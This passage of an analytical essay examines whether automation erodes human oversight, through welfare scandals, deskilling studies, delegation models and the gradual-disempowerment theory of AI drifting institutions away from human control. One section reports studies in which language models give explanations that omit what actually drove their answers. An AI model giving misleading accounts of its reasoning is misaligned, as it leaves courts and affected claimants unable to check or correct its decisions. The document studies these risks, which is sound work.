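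After claimants sued, the agency stopped making these findings by computer alone in 2015 and returned the cases to staff. Its director was moved to other work. Another group of claimants sued over the seizure of their wages and tax refunds (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). The state denied owing them damages until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022, and it then settled for $20 million. The people who could claim a share had waited nearly nine years, and Michigan Public (2022) noted that some who had been wrongly accused could not claim one.

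### Responsibility and repair

These cases strongly support the claim that people can lose control over individual decisions without advanced AI. They support premise 3, as worded, less consistently. Robodebt largely removed human reviewers and left claimants to find the errors. The Dutch risk model is a better example of nominal oversight, because a person looked at each file without knowing why it had been selected. MiDAS produced both kinds of case.

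Political choices also contributed to these failures, and they came before the automation. Australian ministers wanted savings from the welfare budget, and officials designed Robodebt to provide them. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about the scheme, which he denies. Dutch politicians had demanded a hard line on benefit fraud, and Michigan's legislature had set the penalties. If these people had wanted accurate decisions, they could have used the same software and had an officer check the file whenever it found a mismatch.

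But automation meant that carrying out the policies took much less work. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, Australian officers would have needed more than 21 years to review 433,000 people. Some officers would surely have objected, or at least noticed that the payslips didn't match the debts. An official who wants to act unlawfully on a large scale usually needs many other people to cooperate, and software reduces that number.

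People outside the responsible agency played a large part in ending each of these schemes. In Australia, claimants and their lawyers forced the change, and a Senate committee later argued for the Royal Commission in *Accountability and justice*. In the Netherlands, much of the pressure came from journalists and members of parliament, and in Michigan it came from the state's auditor and courts. These outsiders could recognise the errors because the sums were simple. Anyone with a claimant's payslips could redo the averaging by hand and get a different answer.

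A government can end a scheme without holding anyone responsible for it. When the first Robodebt settlement was approved, Bill Shorten (2021), an opposition politician, complained that no minister had been dismissed or demoted, while the Dutch government had resigned over a similar scandal. It was April 2025 before the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) began investigating the people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

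These reversals are weak evidence that failures in automated systems usually get corrected. We know about these three systems because somebody eventually exposed them, and others may be making mistakes that nobody has found. The three cases are also a poor guide to how often automation fails, since some systems have probably worked well and attracted no attention.

### Language models in government offices

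Government agencies now use language models too, mostly for work that comes before a decision. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) at the agencies it examined had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Most government uses of generative AI don't decide anyone's claim, but the boundary between informing a decision and making one isn't always clear. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* uses the term for systems that make or recommend a decision and for those that automate part of the fact-finding that may influence one.

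The UK Home Office has tested language models in this last role. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which saved an average of 23 minutes per case. The other searches and summarises official guidance on conditions in the applicant's country, which saved an average of 37 minutes. The official still decides whether to grant asylum, so formally the Home Office has delegated only reading and searching.

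In practice the summary affects what the official knows about the case. The Home Office found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and removed them from the pilot. In everyday use, someone would have to find such summaries before they could be removed. A reference helps an official check a statement in the summary, but it can't help her notice that the summary left out the applicant's account of being arrested. She would have to read the transcript to find the omission, and then the tool would save her little or no time.

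In 2025, the Scottish Government used Consult, a UK government tool built on a language model, to analyse more than 2,000 responses to a public consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult proposed themes, officials checked and revised them, and the tool then sorted the responses by theme. Because this was Consult's first live use, officials also read every response themselves. They found that the differences between their sorting and the tool's hardly affected which themes ranked highest. This was a sensible way to introduce a tool, but the UK government hopes Consult will eventually save officials 75,000 days of work a year, which it can do only if they stop reading every response.

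Both examples show how an agency could lose some control without changing who signs its decisions, although neither shows this happening. A minister could still choose the policy, and an official could still decide the asylum claim, but both would increasingly depend on summaries that nobody had compared with the originals.

### How language models could change the errors

The older systems could only work with information in fixed fields, such as yearly income or the date of a claim. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described Robodebt as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules. Agencies often needed a person to read a doctor's letter or an account of why somebody left a job, and that person sometimes noticed other problems in the file. A language model can read these documents, so agencies could delegate this work as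 well.

Wrong decisions could also become harder to recognise. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, which was unfair but made people suspicious. A language model could write every claimant a polite, detailed letter citing their own documents and the relevant law. The letter might be convincing even if the decision was wrong.

The reasons an AI system gives for a decision might not be the ones that produced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint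 had changed its answer. Newer models may do better, but a court reviewing a decision would still need some way to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

A court might also find it harder to correct many decisions at once. Every averaged debt depended on the same rule, so when the government conceded that the rule was unlawful, it conceded hundreds of thousands of cases. A language model may make different errors in different files, such as misreading a medical report in one and overlooking a payslip in the next. Each claimant might have a good case, but the cases would have much less in common, so claimants with small losses would find it harder to share the cost of a lawsuit.

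This makes it more important to measure errors. An agency could test a language model on thousands of old cases with known answers to find out how often it is wrong and for whom, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions. A court might then be able to rule on the system's overall error rate as well as on individual mistakes. None of this works if only the agency has the data and it chooses not to run the test.

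Language models could also improve government decisions. People in similar situations sometimes get different answers from different officials, and a model with fixed instructions might treat them more consistently. It could also explain letters to claimants in their own language outside office hours, or help them find the payslips they need. Many Robodebt recipients couldn't reach anyone who understood their debt, so even a fairly unreliable assistant might have been useful to them.

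A model could also look for errors that people had missed, though this would help only an agency that wants to find them. In the invented example of a Robodebt claimant, she had told the agency that she had no income from January. A system that read the whole file could have flagged the conflict before anyone sent a letter. A clerk could have flagged it too, but the department had designed the scheme to need as few clerks as possible.

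### Dependence on suppliers

An agency that uses a language model usually rents it from one of a few companies. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys products for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would offer them ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. The low prices gave agencies a reason to try the products, but after a few years of training staff and adapting records to one of them, an agency might pay much more rather than switch.

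Government software is hard to replace, even when the agency using it is dissatisfied. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched its MiDAS computer system in 2013 and ended its worst use in 2015, when it stopped letting the system make fraud findings on its own. But the agency still had not been able to replace MiDAS by December 2023, when it complained in a response to auditors that the ageing system had caused "tremendous challenges" for the agency, businesses and workers (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

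If a benefits office rents the model it uses to assess claims and the company later withdraws it, a tribunal reviewing a three-year-old decision can't run the model again to see whether a small change in the file would have changed the result. And if the benefits office, the tribunal and the auditor all rent the same model, they may all miss the same error.

This dependence could become less serious if the leading models stopped improving, because competitors would have time to catch up, including developers of open-weight models. An agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so it could keep the model for as long as it needed to explain old decisions. It would still need staff who understood the model well enough to run and test it, and agencies that can't afford caseworkers may struggle to afford such staff.

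### Hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy

Slowing adoption and adding safeguards can also cause problems. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes governments as balancing between "hasty adoption" and "runaway bureaucracy", and asks whether their legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. The two can conflict. A benefits office that tests every change for two years may avoid the next Robodebt, but its claimants might spend those two years waiting for money. People may stop trusting a government that follows every rule but can't do basic tasks such as answering letters.

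The department adopted Robodebt hastily. It launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilot, and planned to test the screens with users only the following year. The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, so the rollout didn't deliver the promised efficiency. A few more months of testing would have cost far less, though it wouldn't have made income averaging lawful.

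Australia's response to the scandal has been much slower. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and agencies would publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The report also suggested a body to audit such systems. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, but an April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily claimed that nothing had changed on either the framework or the audit body.

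The legal scholar Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms made or planned since the scandal better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems. The history of Robodebt supports his view, since the department continued the scheme even with legal advice, an ombudsman and a tribunal in place.

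A government can also end up with both of Narayanan's problems. The New Daily piece describes automated assessments in which a claimant can ask the department or a tribunal for a review, but the reviewer can only order another assessment by the same system. If that description is right, the claimant may wait months for a review in which no person can change the result.

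## Skill loss and recovery

Someone who reviews an automated decision has to know how to make it, or at least how to recognise a bad one. According to premise 4, fewer people would know this each year after a halt, because a machine would be doing the work that used to teach them.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part, because it happens when something unusual has gone wrong and the operator rarely gets to practise it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that plants at the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that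 later operators wouldn't have that experience.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which a person never acquires an ability. An organisation can lose a skill either way. But an operator who has lost the skill may only need practice, while one who never learned it needs a teacher, and after a few decades few teachers may be left.

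### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes people to lose skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

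The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after an adjustment for age and sex. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and that they found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, which is less than they had found without it a few months earlier. The AI may have made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or something else, such as the mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

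It is also odd that these doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, would lose a fifth of their detection rate in about three months. They may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they had got used to a system that pointed things out. If so, a reminder might fix much of the problem.

A stronger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After an adjustment for differences between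 the patients, the less experienced doctors' rate afterwards was no better or worse than their rate before AI.

This trial was prospective and tested the doctors after the AI was gone, but it doesn't settle the question. Its 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. That rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate (31% lower odds) but not a smaller one. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to rely on it. And three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

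Other work on colonoscopy also tends to be reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but it studied only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found it only in the Polish study.

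*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better experiment, in which teams get a checking tool in random order and are then tested without it. Because some teams would have had the tool longer than others at any given date, researchers could separate lost skill from changes that affect every team, such as a new mix of patients.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

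Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising that an instrument had failed. But nobody had tested these pilots before they started flying automated aircraft, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

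Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

If thinking skills do fade faster than physical ones, this is bad news for offices, because a caseworker's job is almost entirely thinking. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. After more than a year without practice, average performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations.

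### Students and new programmers

Most experiments with language models involve people learning something new, so they are evidence about never-skilling. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutor version, and some with only their notes and textbooks. Then everyone took an exam without help. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice but 17% lower in the exam.

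The tutor version ran on the same model, but teachers had given it the solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer. Its users scored 127% higher than the textbook group during practice and about the same in the exam. The redesign therefore avoided the loss but didn't lead to any extra learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which tests another way to stop people from handing over their thinking, treats outperforming people who learn without AI as a further challenge. That may be achievable, since Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that university students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class.

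The Turkish students took their exam soon after practising, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would know a year later. The ordinary chatbot also solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, and a 2026 model would easily do better. That could change the result in either direction, because better answers would mislead students less but also give them less reason to think for themselves.

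Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes this study and randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people who had briefly used AI for mathematics or reading gave up sooner and did worse when they then worked without it. It states that none of these results establishes a durable loss of skill, and cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss.

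An employer who sees only AI-assisted work might overestimate what staff can do without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI system for help, then alone again. In the final stage, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI didn't necessarily cause this gap. But those who asked also solved an average of 0.22 fewer puzzles a minute in the final stage than they had with AI.

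### A model with fixed AI skill

None of these studies shows whether skill would keep falling for years or drop once and then settle. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) addresses this question with a mathematical model. In the main version of the model, the AI's skill stays constant, as it would if AI stopped improving.

Suppose a caseworker handles some files herself and delegates a share p of them to an AI system. Her skill is θ and the AI's is θₐ, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Her skill changes at the rate

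dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

She improves through the files she handles herself and gets worse through the ones she delegates. The decay parameter Δ determines how strongly disuse erodes her skill, and the factor θ(1 − θ) keeps it between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, the share she delegates changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The two squared terms measure how badly she and the AI do the task. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does, and less when it does worse. The parameter κ sets how quickly she adjusts.

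If the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2, the dividing point lies at a human skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3. Suppose she starts out exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates 40% of her files. She gets too little practice to make up for the disuse, so her skill falls below the AI's. She then has a reason to delegate more, which reduces her practice further, and she ends up relying on the AI completely. If she starts by delegating 25% instead, her skill grows past the AI's and she gradually takes all the work back.

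Her skill collapses because she sensibly keeps adjusting how much she delegates according to whether she or the AI is currently better. If a rule held her delegation at 30%, her skill would settle at 0.54 wherever it had started. At a constant 40%, it would settle at 0.43, which is worse but far from a collapse.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI enlarges the region that leads to complete reliance. With an AI skill of 0.8, an equally skilled caseworker would slide into complete reliance if she delegated more than 11% of her files. Human skill is therefore safer if AI stops improving at a lower level. That isn't necessarily better for claimants, because a caseworker who relies completely on the AI performs exactly as well as the AI. Her missing skill matters when the system fails or somebody has to check it.

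The same mathematics suggests that the office can help the caseworker recover by making delegation slightly less attractive, for instance by requiring a short written assessment before she delegates each file. She then acts as if the AI were worse than it is. Adding a penalty of 0.11 to the AI's squared loss of 0.25 has the same effect on her choices as lowering its skill from 0.5 to 0.4. The dividing point moves to 43% delegation, so the caseworker who started at 40% recovers.

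The model exaggerates by having everyone eventually become perfect without AI and end up at one extreme or the other with it. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's variants, people learn by studying the AI's output and so keep some of their skill even when they delegate everything. The model also assumes that the caseworker gets feedback on her work. Many caseworkers never find out which refusals were wrong, so they might misjudge the AI for years, and those who overestimate it are more likely to become reliant on it. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a qualitative picture, and nobody has measured Δ or κ in a real office.

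### A threshold for society and mandatory practice

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations for a whole society. If H is human capability, D is delegation and K is the AI's fixed capability, then

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the model, practice raises people's capability at a rate set by α, and disuse lowers it at a rate set by β. A small number ε makes relearning possible even when capability has fallen to zero. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are. They also delegate more when the average delegation D̄ is high, because of social pressure.

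In simulations of this model, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as the AI's is below 0.80. It drops to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 when the AI reaches 0.90. Park and colleagues conclude that there is a critical threshold around 0.85. If they were right, a slightly lower plateau in AI capability could leave people far more capable.

The evidence for a threshold at that level is weak. Park and colleagues estimated β in four fields from one data point each, and one adjustable number can always match one data point. For medicine, they used the Polish colonoscopy result, but the Norwegian trial would have given a β close to zero. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of capability. They cite Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) for the failure rate, a study of what pilots think about while automation flies the plane.

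Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. But students with internet access may still do their own algebra, and the pandemic and curriculum changes in the same period could also have affected scores. They acknowledge that these data can't establish a cause.

Park and colleagues placed real AI systems on the scale by dividing each model's scores on four tests by the scores of human experts. This puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. By this measure, a plateau in 2023 would already have come too late to be safe. However, GPT-4 could pass professional exams without being able to do the jobs they lead to, so a ratio of test scores is a poor guide to how much work people would delegate. Park and colleagues themselves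 treat the ratios as upper bounds.

The paper's simulation doesn't support its most practical claim, that people could preserve most of their capability by doing 20% of tasks without AI. When AI capability is 0.90, requiring this much practice raises human capability from 0.159 to 0.305. That is a 92% increase, but it leaves people with less than a third of full capability. To keep more than half, they would have to do 40% of tasks without AI.

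Huang and Vishnoi's formula for constant delegation gives an even less encouraging result. If a caseworker delegates 80% of her files and Δ is 2, her skill settles at 0.11. She would keep at least half of her skill only if Δ were 0.25 or less. So handling the other 20% of files herself could be enough to maintain a skill that fades slowly but far too little for one that fades fast.

Practice can also take a lot of staff time. Suppose a file takes an hour by hand and six minutes with the AI. An office with 100 files needs 10 hours of staff time if it uses the AI for all of them, but 28 hours if staff do 20 by hand. This is still much less than the 100 hours it needed before the AI, but a manager with a backlog would notice the difference. She might do better to have a few people practise a lot than everyone practise a little. She could also count random checks of the AI's decisions as practice,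 if reviewers work out their own answers before seeing the AI's.

Judging by aviation, mandatory practice can work when somebody enforces it. Regulators require airline pilots to pass regular simulator checks, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Airlines have strong reasons to cooperate, because a crash is public and very costly. A benefits office whose staff have forgotten how to assess a claim may face no comparable event.

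People also get practice when the AI breaks down. In Park and colleagues' simulations, human capability is 0.13 if the AI never fails and 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Engineers would probably keep making AI systems more reliable after capability stopped improving, so people would get less of this practice.

### Junior staff and undocumented knowledge

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members loses it. For example, if an office has 100 assessors evenly spread in age from 25 to 65 and stops hiring, 25 of them will retire every ten years. After 20 years it will have 50 assessors left, the youngest aged 45. Their average experience will have risen from 20 years to 30, so the office may look more expert than before, even though it has nobody to replace them when they retire.

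When staff leave, they often take knowledge that isn't in any manual. Rohde describes managers who see plausible output from an AI system, assume it has replaced the ability needed to produce that output, and hire fewer people. In the METR trial he cites, experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as which older versions the software still had to work with. People usually learn such things by working alongside someone who knows them.

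Staff sometimes notice that they are losing skills. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), people who worked with an AI planning system reported that they had become worse at planning manually and at checking quality. One compared the skill to a shrinking muscle. Another doubted that anyone could persuade management to care while the team was 15% faster. These are workers' impressions, not test results, but they match Rohde's account of why an organisation might do nothing about skill loss.

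Young workers may already be finding it harder to start their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed American payroll records. They found that from late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after accounting for changes at each firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. An August 2026 update put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

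A rival explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and trainees learn less when their colleagues aren't around. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023). Before the pandemic, engineers in the same building as their whole team got 22% more feedback on their code than those with distant teammates. That advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed. If remote work makes beginners harder to train, employers have a reason to prefer experienced applicants even without AI.

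Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result holds when they leave out occupations suited to remote work, which is evidence against remote work being the whole explanation. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may also have contributed. The supply of future experts shrinks whatever the cause. But if remote work is the main cause, the decline is weak evidence of what would happen after a halt in AI progress, and employers could reverse some of it by having teams work together in person again.

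### Whether a plateau would revive training

People may also stop investing in skills because they expect AI to make them worthless. A recognised plateau would change that calculation. Suppose a skill adds w to a worker's yearly income, she discounts future income at a rate r, and each year there is a chance q that AI makes the skill worthless. If we ignore retirement, learning it is worth about

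w / (r + q)

A skill that brings in an extra $10,000 a year is worth $50,000 at a discount rate of 5% and a 15% yearly chance of obsolescence. If everyone knew that AI had stopped improving, the chance of obsolescence would fall to nearly zero and the skill would be worth nearly $200,000. An $80,000 course that teaches it would then become a good investment.

Premise 4 has a weakness. If AI stopped improving, students could choose a profession knowing roughly what AI would be able to do when they graduated, and universities could teach them to find errors in a system that would still be in use ten years later. As experienced assessors retired, those who remained could demand higher pay, which would attract others to the job.

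Predictions that AI will replace a profession don't always stop people from training for it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them, and American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025.

But the revival could come late, since nobody can tell a plateau from a pause until years afterwards. Employers would also still have a reason not to hire beginners. Suppose a trainee costs $50,000 a year for three years and does routine work worth $35,000 a year while she learns. Training her costs the employer a net $45,000. If an AI system can do the same routine work for $5,000 a year, having her do it saves the employer only $5,000 a year, and the net cost of training her rises to $135,000, even if the AI never improves.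 The employer also risks losing her to a competitor as soon as she is useful, so each firm would prefer that another did the training. Public funding could solve this problem, as it does for many doctors, but someone has to notice the shortage early enough to ask for it.

Relearning is probably faster than the more pessimistic models predict. Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They estimate the timescale of recovery from nothing as about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. But if people stop delegating completely, solving their equation gives only about 4.6/α to get from zero to half of full capability, because even a little skill makes further learning faster. If their estimate of α from the school data is read as a yearly rate, this comes to about 350 years. That figure is implausible, because it would also mean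 that a child starting from nothing needs 350 years to become half competent at mathematics.

Huang and Vishnoi's equation gives a similar result. Without any delegation, someone whose skill has fallen to 0.01 takes about three times as long to get back to 0.5 as someone whose skill has fallen to 0.25. In both models the loss is reversible once people stop delegating, but both assume that an institution can tolerate bad or slow work while they relearn.

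Relearning gets much harder when nobody is left to teach. Around 2000, the US nuclear weapons programme needed more of a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the programme had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The programme didn't make usable Fogbank again until 2008, and spent $69 million on the last stage of the effort alone. Investigators found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients that modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity, so even perfect records of what they knew wouldn't have been enough.

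## From weak oversight to disempowerment

It took the US government years to relearn how to make Fogbank, but it remained in charge of its weapons programme throughout. An organisation can lose an important skill without anyone losing the power to steer it. Premise 5 is the larger claim that losses in many separate institutions reinforce one another until people can't steer those institutions.

### Kulveit and colleagues' six claims

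The fullest account of how this could happen is still *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line both by acting on them deliberately and by supplying work and thought that the systems can't do without.
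3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If many systems drift at once, people probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps to the point where they can't feed themselves.

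The second claim is central to the theory. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. Explicit control is deliberate steering, for example by voting, regulation, lawsuits or consumer choice. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that lets its population starve soon runs short of taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to keep people fed. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate implicit alignment because we have never seen a society without it.

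Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people might live better than they do now while their share of wealth and influence shrinks to almost nothing. Absolute disempowerment means they can no longer meet basic needs, for instance because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. Permanent relative disempowerment would be enough for the conclusion of the six-premise argument.

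The "incremental" development in the paper's subtitle is still progress, so the theory doesn't necessarily cover a plateau. The summary of a later conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the main cause as machines that can compete with people even in decision-making, art and companionship. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise describes gradual disempowerment as what happens by default while AI develops into superintelligence. If AI stops improving halfway, some steps of the theory won't apply, though others still may.

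### Wages when automation stops part-way

In the theory's account of the economy, companies first replace workers with AI. Wages fall, so workers have less to spend, and companies increasingly serve whoever still has money, which may be other automated companies. AI systems also take over decisions about what to build and where to invest. Eventually people have little influence on the economy as workers, customers or managers.

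The paper's chart of wages is very relevant to a plateau. It shows wages rising at first as machines take over more tasks, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Wages collapse only when the share of tasks machines can't do approaches zero. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a similar result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), although in their model wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in machines.

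A small model shows why. Suppose that an economy needs many kinds of tasks, and that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. (Technically, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half.) Machines can do a share a of the tasks, and there are K machines per worker. Output per worker is then

Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

and the wage, which is what one more worker would add to output, is

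w = ((1 − a)·Y)²

The second formula holds until the wage falls to 1, which is what a single machine earns in these units and also the wage before automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 100 machines per worker and full automation, a worker earns as much as before any automation, but the economy produces 101 times as much, so workers' share of output has fallen from 100% to 1%. This is relative disempowerment, and it could become absolute if land or energy became more expensive as the economy grew.

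If automation stops at 70%, workers do much better. Increasing machines per worker from 10 to 100 more than doubles the wage and raises workers' share of output from 65% to 95%. Machines become plentiful, but the tasks they can't do limit total output, so the people who do those tasks can charge a lot. Cheaper computing after a halt would therefore strengthen workers on average, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken them.

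That result depends on people's tasks being hard to do without. If companies could redesign their products to need fewer of those tasks, more machines would reduce workers' share. In the model, every worker can also move freely to the remaining tasks, which a 55-year-old translator may be unable to do. The model also doesn't measure how much control people have. A caseworker who signs 500 refusals a day might earn an excellent salary because the system still needs a person to sign them, but have no time to read any of them.

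A halt in late 2026 would leave the economy far from the right end of the paper's chart. OpenAI's agents complete about half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks at a company whose work suits them unusually well, and none of the models Hong tried met the standard for an employee. Nursing a patient or rewiring a house would still require a person. So the collapse in wages, and the resulting loss of customers' influence, would probably not happen. AI systems could still take over many investment decisions, because companies can delegate those without replacing anyone else.

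### Taxpayers, officials and soldiers

States depend on people for tax revenue, and would still do so if AI stopped improving. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing automated companies and so has little reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. This would require automated companies to produce most of the country's income with few employees.

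Oil-exporting countries offer a partial test of this worry because their governments can get rich without taxing citizens much. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which covers 113 countries, found that oil exporters tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil made governments more authoritarian. Independence from taxpayers may therefore matter less than Kulveit and colleagues expect, even with full automation.

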